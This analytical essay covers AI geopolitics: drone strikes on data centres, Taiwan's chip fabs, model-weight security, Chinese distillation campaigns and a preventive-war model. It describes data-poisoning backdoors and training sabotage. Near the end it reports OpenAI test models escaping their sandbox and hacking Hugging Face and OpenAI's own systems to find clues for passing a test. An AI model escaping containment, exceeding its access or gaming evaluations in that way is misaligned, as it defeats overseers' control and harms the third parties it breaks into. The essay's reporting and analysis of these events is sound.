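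Ukraine has protected itself more cheaply by keeping copies of critical government data in allied European countries. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* notes that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure also runs on AWS, which can move services between countries. Russian law instead requires companies to store data in Russia, where a few Yandex sites had become essential to everyday services.

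Russian companies are discussing with their government whether to build data centres in countries that Moscow considers friendly, according to the Russian outlet RBC. Klimarev expects many of them to rent servers in Europe instead, though sanctions would surely limit how much they could rent. Either choice would put the computing out of range of Ukrainian drones, but a foreign government could seize the equipment or switch it off. Ukraine faces less of this risk because the countries that host its computing are allies.

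In August, before the October strikes, President Vladimir Putin gave the Russian state the power to take over critically important infrastructure that it judges poorly protected against drones. Owners now have a strong reason to put up nets and screens, but they depend on the state for air defences. Reiners points out that Russia does not have enough air defences to cover such a big country. Yandex changed its user agreement so that it is not liable for losses from drone attacks, which leaves customers to bear that risk or keep copies of their data elsewhere.

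### Counting the attacks of 2026

By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Adding the five Russian sites and at least one site for each of the eight Ukrainian companies brings the total to about eighteen. A higher figure of 27 attacks in 2026, credited to NBC News, is plausible because Russia and Iran both struck some places more than once. Any total depends on whether one counts buildings or separate strikes, and whether one includes near misses and unfinished sites such as Balakovo.

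Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told Scientific American that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became common. Among the places hit, only the two Yandex sites and the data centre at Sharif University in Tehran are publicly reported to have trained language models.

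## Taiwan's chip factories in a war

Russia struggles to replace AI chips because Nvidia and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) no longer supply it. A war over Taiwan could leave nearly every AI developer, including the American ones, with the same problem, because TSMC has most of its factories there. China claims the island as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force.

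### Why AI chips come from Taiwan

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. These companies design their chips and pay TSMC to make them. The best AI chips need extremely small features, which few factories can print reliably. Samsung and Intel are the only other companies close to matching TSMC. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a nominal size in nanometres (nm), and a lower number means a newer process.

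Taiwan makes all of TSMC's 2nm chips, the company's newest, which entered volume production there at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Taiwan is often said to make 92% of the world's most advanced chips, but that figure uses 2019 data and counts any chip below 10nm as advanced. TSMC has since begun making such chips in Arizona.

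| Arizona plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3nm | Built, with machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2nm and its successor A16 | Under construction | Possibly 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | CoWoS | Planned | By 2029 |

The first of these factories, or "fabs", was contributing to TSMC's profits by July. That month, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that work had begun on the site of a fourth. TSMC scheduled the ground-breaking of a fifth phase for 4 December, according to *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (EconoTimes, 2026).

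Chips made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's CoWoS method mounts the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a thin silicon base so that data can move between them quickly. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that the vast majority of Arizona-made chips travel to Taiwan for this step. If work in Taiwan stopped now, many of those chips would go unfinished unless another company could package them.

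TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, has said the six fabs originally planned for Arizona would hold about 30% of the company's capacity at 2nm and below. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports that even this share will be hard to reach, because TSMC is expanding faster at home and because Arizona has a worker shortage and strict air pollution rules. Thirteen of the nearly 20 fabs TSMC has in progress worldwide are in Taiwan. The proposed campus in Texas would not open until 2031. American AI developers will therefore depend on Taiwan for at least the rest of this decade.

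### If China captured the plants intact

In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force. He said an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable because they rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and help in diagnosing faults.

The supply chain supports Liu's claim, though he had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces what a fab needs from abroad. Japan supplies speciality chemicals and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which a machine prints the circuit. Design software comes mainly from the United States and Europe. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over several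 months, so a shortage of one chemical or a fault in one type of machine can stop the whole line.

EUV machines cost over €200 million each and need many technicians to keep them running. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, these specialists would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan during an invasion. China might detain some of TSMC's own engineers, as the Soviet Union did with German rocket specialists, but those engineers could do little in a fab without Japanese chemicals or Dutch spare parts.

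China would still gain something from capturing the factories. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, already makes fairly advanced chips on older ASML machines, and its engineers could take a captured EUV machine apart to study it. Some production lines for older chips might run again with Chinese materials. These gains would help China's industry over time, but would not give it a working source of the best AI chips soon after an invasion.

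ASML and TSMC may also be able to disable the machines remotely. Bloomberg reported this in 2024, citing unnamed sources, in an article the South China Morning Post carried as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. The Bangkok Post's version adds that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines, and that American officials had privately worried about what would happen to the fabs. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the method would work after China had cut Taiwan's communications, or whether skilled engineers could reverse it. This may not matter much, because the machines would soon stop working anyway without ASML's parts and maintenance.

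### Destruction and shutdown

TSMC's main fabs are on Taiwan's west coast, which faces China and has the ports and beaches an invader would need. Fighting there could wreck the fabs even if both sides wanted to spare them. A fab can also stop working without a direct hit, since its machines need very clean air, steady power and almost no vibration.

Rebuilding would take years. TSMC needed more than three years to get its first Arizona fab from ground-breaking to volume production, in peacetime and with help from its Taiwanese engineers. ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so a company that lost hundreds of them would have to wait for replacements however much it could pay.

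China could also shut the fabs without damaging them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and usually stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates roughly half its electricity. A blockade would cut off fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and keep finished chips from leaving. China could then offer to let production resume in return for concessions, which it could not do if it had destroyed the fabs.

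If Taiwan's fabs were blockaded, destroyed or captured by China, the world would at first lose most of its new AI chips. The fabs might recover within months of a short blockade, but if they were destroyed, the world would lose several years of production. If China held the fabs, their recovery would depend on whether foreign governments let ASML and the other suppliers serve them.

### Threatening to destroy the plants

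In *Broken Nest*, published in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) propose using the fabs' destruction as a deterrent. They argue that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, which makes the American threat to fight less credible. They favor deterrence by punishment, which means convincing Chinese leaders that victory would leave them worse off. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

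Under McKinney and Harris's plan, the United States and Taiwan would prepare to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. An automatic mechanism might trigger the destruction once the invasion was confirmed, so that China could not count on Taiwanese leaders backing down. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to the engineers and plan their evacuation. Taiwan could also announce that it would fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, and the United States would organise a ban on chip exports to China. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter a Nazi attack. Their plan would combine the threats against China with reassurance that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, to make peace easier for China to accept.

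Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that there was no need because TSMC could not produce advanced chips without foreign equipment. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone else blowing up Taiwan's facilities.

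Chen's argument is a serious problem for the proposal. If a captured fab will not run, China already expects to lose its output, and a threat to blow it up adds little deterrence. Destroying the fab would keep Chinese engineers from studying the machines and rule out a restart after a settlement, but most of the additional harm would fall on Taiwan. An automatic trigger would add to that harm by destroying the fabs even if Taiwan went on to defeat the invasion.

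*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, adds that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles. This objection is weaker than Chen's, because a chip made during an invasion would probably reach a finished missile too late to be useful. The article's stronger argument is that a threat does not become effective just because it would hurt the side that makes it. It proposes threatening China with a chip embargo instead, which would leave Taiwan's industry intact.

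Taiwan might not get to decide whether its fabs are destroyed. Elbridge Colby, President Trump's 2025 choice for under secretary of defence for policy, said in 2024 that the fabs must not fall into Chinese hands. Tom's Hardware reports that he did not want to leave their destruction to Taiwan's government or military. Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, worries about an extreme case in which the United States destroys the Taiwanese fabs and relies on those in Arizona. According to NOWnews, he told an interviewer that treating the fabs as Taiwan's main protection could make the situation more dangerous.

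### Do the fabs deter an invasion?

Many people believe that the chip industry already protects Taiwan, even without a threat to destroy the factories. According to this "silicon shield" argument, China will not attack because it needs the chips, and other countries would defend Taiwan because they need them too.

Pham and Scholten accept part of the argument. They point out that a self-sufficient TSMC would be a reason to invade, since China could seize the fabs and take the lead in the industry. They think the network of foreign suppliers protects Taiwan, because an invader could not capture it. Their own statistical study finds that trade still discourages armed conflict, but that the effect depends on what countries trade, especially on goods nobody can replace. A pattern across many pairs of countries is limited evidence about Taiwan, because few of those pairs have a dispute as deep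 as the one between China and Taiwan.

Young also questions whether countries would go to war just for chips, though he thinks they might help Taiwan for wider security reasons, including its position in the chain of islands off China's coast. He says TSMC dislikes the comparison to a shield because a shield is usually the first thing an enemy hits. As TSMC's Arizona factories expand, the United States will have less to lose from a war that stops production in Taiwan.

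One objection to both the shield and the plan to destroy the fabs is that Beijing's aims in Taiwan are not mainly about chips. The Chinese government had claimed the island for almost four decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. Soon after McKinney and Harris published their article, China's Taiwan Affairs Office carried a reply saying that Beijing's pursuit of reunification "is definitely not for TSMC".

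The objection refutes the claim that China would hold back merely because it could not capture a working fab. It is weaker against the claim that losing chips would be one of the harms of a war. McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders also want economic growth, stability at home and a modernised country by 2035, and have long tolerated the situation in Taiwan rather than risk these goals. That seems right for a government deciding whether to attack this year or wait. It is much less convincing for one that believes it is about to lose Taiwan permanently, which is why McKinney and Harris want to reassure Beijing as well as threaten it.

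The embargo proposed in The National Interest has the same limitation, because it could only increase China's losses from an invasion. Chen's objection holds whatever Beijing wants, because it concerns how much destroying the factories would add to the losses China already expects. The long peace since TSMC became important is weak evidence that the chip industry protects Taiwan, because China also did not invade when Taiwan had no advanced chips.

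### What one or two years without chips would cost

A country's AI capacity depends on the chips it has installed. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, those chips would keep working, but the supply of new ones would fall. Because the installed stock has been growing so fast, even a short interruption would leave a country with far less capacity than it expected to have.

The world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. Suppose that a country has 100 units of compute, expects the same growth to continue, and then receives no new chips at all. If none of its existing chips fail, its position is:

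| Time without new chips | Expected compute | Actual compute | Actual as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| One year | 260 | 100 | 38% |
| Two years | 676 | 100 | 15% |

The share starts at 100% and is divided by 2.6 each year. If growth matched the faster rate of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled, the share would be 33% after one year and 11% after two. Some chips would also fail, and their owners could not replace them. But shipments already on their way would soften the shortage in the first few months, and better software would let developers do more with the chips they had.

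### Who would lose more

The United States has much more compute than China and receives many more new chips, so it would lose far more of its expected capacity. China's wider economy might suffer more, however, because it is more exposed to semiconductor shortages in general.

If a world with 1,000 units of compute divided them as Epoch AI estimates that sales since 2022 have been divided, the United States would have 720 and China 100, a lead of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China. Combining these figures with growth of 2.6 times gives a rough picture of the position a year later:

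| One year later | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs running, China buys freely | 1,872 | 260 | 7 to 1 |
| Fabs running, China cut off | 1,872 | 137 | 14 to 1 |
| Fabs destroyed | 720 | 137 | 5 to 1 |

The assumptions behind the last row favor China. One is that Chinese factories keep producing as before, although Taiwan might attack them and they rely on some foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it had to use only Chinese-made memory. Another assumption is that the United States gets nothing from Arizona, Samsung or Intel.

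Even on these assumptions, China, adding 37 units a year, would need about seventeen years to match the American stock, though its output would presumably grow in that time. Destroying the fabs would stop the United States from pulling further ahead but leave it with a large advantage.

### Export controls and the incentive to attack

If China can buy chips freely, losing the fabs reduces its compute from 260 units to 137 in this example. If export controls have already cut it off, its compute does not fall, and the American lead shrinks from 14:1 to 5:1. A state that cannot buy the chips has less reason to protect the factories that make them, and may gain from their destruction. Export controls meant to slow China's AI programme could therefore weaken the silicon shield.

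The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations, which Pham and Scholten discuss, supports this worry. Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a state that depends heavily on trade may go to war when it expects to lose access. Japan, for example, seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. The parallel with Taiwan is incomplete because Japan could use the captured oil. China probably could not make the chips itself, so its motive would have to be denying them to its rivals.

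China also has less to lose than it once did, because its own industry supplies more of its AI chips. Chinese companies shipped about 41% of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, according to IDC research cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That figure overstates their share of the computing power sold, since their cards are generally less powerful than Nvidia's best.

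But the same research shows that China was far from cut off. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards there in 2025, 55% of the total, and smugglers brought in more. Chinese companies also need Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and other products that the controls don't cover. China therefore still has a reason to want the fabs intact.

There is no public evidence that Chinese leaders see the fabs' destruction as an opportunity. The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, and China has since responded mainly by building its own industry, smuggling chips and restricting its own exports. Four years without an invasion don't prove that the controls have no effect on whether China invades, since a government might make that decision only once in a generation. But the gain in relative AI capacity would have to outweigh the military, economic and political damage of a war over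 Taiwan. That seems plausible only if Chinese leaders expected AI to decide the balance of power or already wanted to invade for other reasons.

Relaxing the controls would give China more to lose from a war, but also more compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that approving exports of Nvidia's B30A chip would greatly shrink the 31-fold American advantage in new compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output, so China could not soon make up for the controls by itself. If the United States lifted them to protect Taiwan, it would give up much of its lead for a deterrent of uncertain strength.

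## Stealing models and corrupting their training

China can also copy American models to narrow the gap that export controls have opened. The owner may not notice the theft. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights and leave without altering the original file.

Stolen weights give the thief a complete working model. Stolen methods help it build its own models, and it can get them from an insider or by breaking into a developer's internal systems. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require a break-in, because the developer can often get those answers by opening a customer account.

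### How well developers protect their weights

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
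| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct routes of attack in the report, which the security company's chief executive co-wrote. One weakness is that copies of the weights exist in too many places. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

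The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, which helps the defender. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, so that theft would take longer and be easier to detect. Anthropic said these measures were not designed to stop a state that had specifically targeted it.

Level 5 still seems to be some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 requirements for AI developers, aims for 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan those years ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level, covering sabotage as well as theft. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at level 2 or 3, though some may have improved since.

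If a developer claimed to have reached level 5, outsiders would have trouble checking. The best available test would be a simulated attack by an intelligence agency such as America's National Security Agency (NSA), which would probably not publish the result.

### Stealing methods

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the same approach to methods and know-how. It lists 44 routes of attack and sets out five levels of its own. RAND's researchers consider methods far harder to contain than weights. A thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

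In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. They said he began copying the files in May 2022 and Google did not find out for about a year and a half. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

In early 2023, an intruder stole information from an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company concluded that a private individual was responsible and did not tell the FBI.

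### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The leading American companies forbid competitors to distil them, and Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer.

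Anthropic's later counts are much higher. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
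| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages assume that the two longest campaigns ran for the full three months. On that basis, DeepSeek appears to have been copying much faster than Moonshot, which the totals don't show. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures should not be added together.

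Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept copies for training.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, made similar accusations. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered the campaigns.

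The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The mistake does not undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

Anthropic's report contains some evidence that Beijing was not closely supervising the companies. Moonshot passed on requests that included surveillance records from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. DeepSeek relayed work on a case management system for a Chinese police force. A government running the campaigns would probably not have wanted an American company to receive this material.

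China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique. It also objected to security agencies intervening for private businesses, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

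The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, and the ministry's argument does not address the charge that Chinese companies used false identities and stolen payment cards. The exact numbers are harder to judge because they come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

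### What distillation can transfer

A model trained on another model's answers learns to imitate them, but its developer does not get the other model's weights or learn how the rival developer trained them. A White House memo in April said that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Defense One (2026).

Distillation can still transfer valuable abilities. Anthropic says that training on answers that include a model's reasoning improves performance even on subjects the answers barely touch. In the company's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even though the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. The safeguards that make Claude refuse such requests did not carry over. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the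 answers less useful for training.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation, or training on another model's answers, contributed to the ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's strongest model. The article also reports leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Distillation reduces the computing a developer needs but doesn't give it more chips.

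The Chinese companies accused of distilling American models also do their own research, and a distilled model gives them a better starting point for it. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", which would be true if they did nothing but copy.

### Spoiling a rival's training

The American agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect a customer is distilling the models. Companies can also limit the depth of the reasoning or switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This is a mild form of sabotage because it makes a rival's training data worse, though the rival can avoid it by not taking the answers. The main danger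 is that honest customers who look suspicious will get worse answers without knowing it.

A state could go further and interfere with a rival's training from inside. Training runs often go wrong on their own. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Poor data or badly chosen settings can also produce a disappointing model. If an intruder quietly corrupted some of the data or made the equipment slightly less reliable, the engineers would probably suspect one of these causes first, and they would have no undamaged version of the same run to compare it with. Iran's engineers also looked for ordinary causes first while Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges.

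However, damage small enough to escape notice may not achieve much. Large developers use smaller training runs to predict how well a model will perform, so a big shortfall would make them search for the cause. The saboteur also would not know how good the model would otherwise have been, and could only guess how much the sabotage had delayed the developer.

In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for what it called malicious interference with the training of models in a research project. ByteDance said rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. No state was involved, but the case shows that someone with ordinary access can disrupt training.

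Poisoning lets an attacker corrupt a model without breaking into the developer's systems, by planting material where the developer is likely to collect training data, such as on public websites. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of several sizes and found that about 250 poisoned documents could make each of them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on over twenty times as much text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be nearly impossible for a leading model.

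This finding only partly supports Help Net Security's conclusion that sabotaging a rival by contaminating its training data would take few resources. The poisoned models worked normally unless the phrase appeared, so the experiment did not show that an attacker with few resources could make a model worse in general or delay its developer. The method would suit a state that wanted a rival's model to fail at a chosen moment. The evidence is limited even for that purpose, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading one, and producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. An attacker would also need to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the effect would have to survive later training.

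If a state has already sabotaged a rival's training, the public may well not know. The developer might have blamed the damage on its own mistakes. If it found the real cause, it would have reason to keep quiet so as not to alarm investors or show the saboteur how well the operation had worked.

### How theft changes the motive for an attack

A state has less reason to attack the leader in AI if it can keep copying the leader's models. For example, Alibaba and DeepSeek would lose a source of training data if China destroyed the data centres that run Claude.

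This holds only for a state whose main worry is falling behind. If a government fears what its rival will do with superintelligence, or that the rival will lose control of it, a copy of an earlier model does not make it much safer. A stolen model is also less useful to a state that lacks the chips to run it or build on it. For that reason, Transformer considers export controls a better response to Chinese copying than sanctions on the companies that do it.

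The leader has more reason to keep its best models secret. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. If American developers kept all their strongest models for internal use, Chinese companies could no longer distil them, and Beijing would find it harder to tell how far ahead the Americans were. It might then overestimate their lead and conclude that it must act soon.

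So far the public dispute over distillation has led to threats of economic measures. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

### Working out who is responsible

Investigators used to treat an intruder's skill as a sign of government involvement, because few other groups could run a large and sophisticated operation. Anthropic reports that this sign is no longer reliable. The people it caught misusing Claude included a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator, each running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

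Other clues can still point to an attacker. Anthropic linked one operation to Russian espionage because an operator spoke Russian and the methods and targets resembled those of earlier Russian campaigns, but a careful imitator could fake some of these signs. Intruders also use other people's identities. One criminal group spent about three weeks attacking new victims with an access key for AI services that it had stolen from an earlier victim. In the distillation cases, accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

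In July 2026, an autonomous system with no human attacker directing it broke into the network of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets. When the company announced this on 16 July, it did not know whose system it was. Its staff suspected a leading model because the attack was so sophisticated, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. People familiar with the incident said the system had done in hours what would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks (Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*).

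On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment with their usual safeguards off. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, they escaped and went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold clues to passing the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. A company whose test models can get that far is unlikely to be ready for an attack by a determined state.

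With OpenAI's help, Hugging Face learned the source of the intrusion within days. OpenAI might have been slower to come forward if its models had broken into DeepSeek or a Chinese ministry. During a crisis, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken such an intrusion for an American government operation and would have had little reason to believe the government's denial.

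## Whether the United States or China would strike first

If Chinese officials would not believe an American denial about a past cyber attack, they would have even less reason to trust an American promise about the future. Suppose the United States were a year away from AI that would give it overwhelming military power, and it promised never to use that power against China. Once it had the AI, nobody could make it keep the promise. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the president who made the promise, they could not know what the next one would want. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is a standard explanation for preventive war.

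War is wasteful, so two states can usually both do better with a deal that reflects what each would expect to win by fighting. But a state that is growing stronger will be able to demand new terms later. Its declining rival may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked. James Fearon set out this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell generalised it in 2006. As *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out, Powell showed that this can happen even when both sides have complete information. Better intelligence or franker diplomacy would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

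Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation. Many historians count Germany in 1914 as an example. Its generals expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917 and thought their chances in a war would only get worse.

### A simple model

Suppose two states share a benefit, such as territory and influence, worth 1 in each period. The declining state wins a war with probability p if it fights now, but its chance falls to q if it waits until the next period. A war permanently destroys a share d of the benefit, and the winner keeps all the rest from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one.

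A benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1−δ) in total. The declining state would win what the war left of this with probability p, so:

Value of war now = p(1−d)/(1−δ)

To prevent a war, the rising state can offer at most the whole benefit for one period, which is worth 1. After that it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at its new, lower strength. This gives:

Value of waiting, at most = 1 + δq(1−d)/(1−δ)

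If war is worth more than even this best offer, no deal can prevent it. Multiplying both values by 1−δ and rearranging gives the condition for war:

(1−d)(p−δq) > 1−δ

The table shows three cases with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so war follows when the left side exceeds 0.1. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

| Case | q | d | War now | Waiting, at most | Left side | Result |
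|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain shift, limited war | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 1.72 | 0.328 | War |
| Certain shift, nuclear retaliation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.041 | No war |
| 10% chance of the shift, limited war | 0.46 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 4.31 | 0.069 | No war |

In the last case, leaders think there is a 90% chance that q will stay at 0.5 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, which averages 0.46. They would attack if they thought the fall was more than about 21% likely, so they could start a war to prevent a fall that they thought probably wouldn't happen.

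If war would destroy 90% of the benefit, no shift in power is large enough to justify it. Even if the declining state expected to have no chance of winning later, the left side would be only 0.05. But in the model, losing everything to a rival is no worse than getting nothing. A government that expected a rival to destroy its country might think that even a nuclear war offered a better chance of survival.

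### If an attack only delays the rival

The model assumes that victory permanently removes the rival as a threat. Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually only delayed them, and an attack on data centres would probably do the same. The model can allow for this by assuming that the attack only postpones the shift in power, and that the attacker gets half of what survives the war until the shift and a tenth afterwards.

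If each period is a year, an attack that delays the shift by two years is worth 1.67, slightly less than the 1.72 for waiting. A three-year delay raises the attack's value to 1.90, making it better than waiting. A Pentagon spokesman said the 2025 strikes on Iran caused a delay of close to two years, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said it was many years. In the most careful American study of a possible attack on China's nuclear programme in 1964, the expected delay was four or five years. That would have been long enough to justify an attack in this example, but only if China's response had caused no more than the 20% loss assumed here.

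An attacker can strike again when the rival recovers, but it has to find the new sites and accept the losses and risks again. The attack might also convince the rival that it can't live safely alongside the attacker, which would make the rival more likely to use any strength it later gains aggressively.

The model applies poorly to covert sabotage. An operation that nobody traced would destroy very little of the shared benefit and leave trade and diplomacy intact, so delaying the rival by even a few months could justify it. A government could therefore choose sabotage for much weaker reasons than it would need for open war, and without believing that AI would transform the balance of power.

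### What makes an attack over AGI more likely

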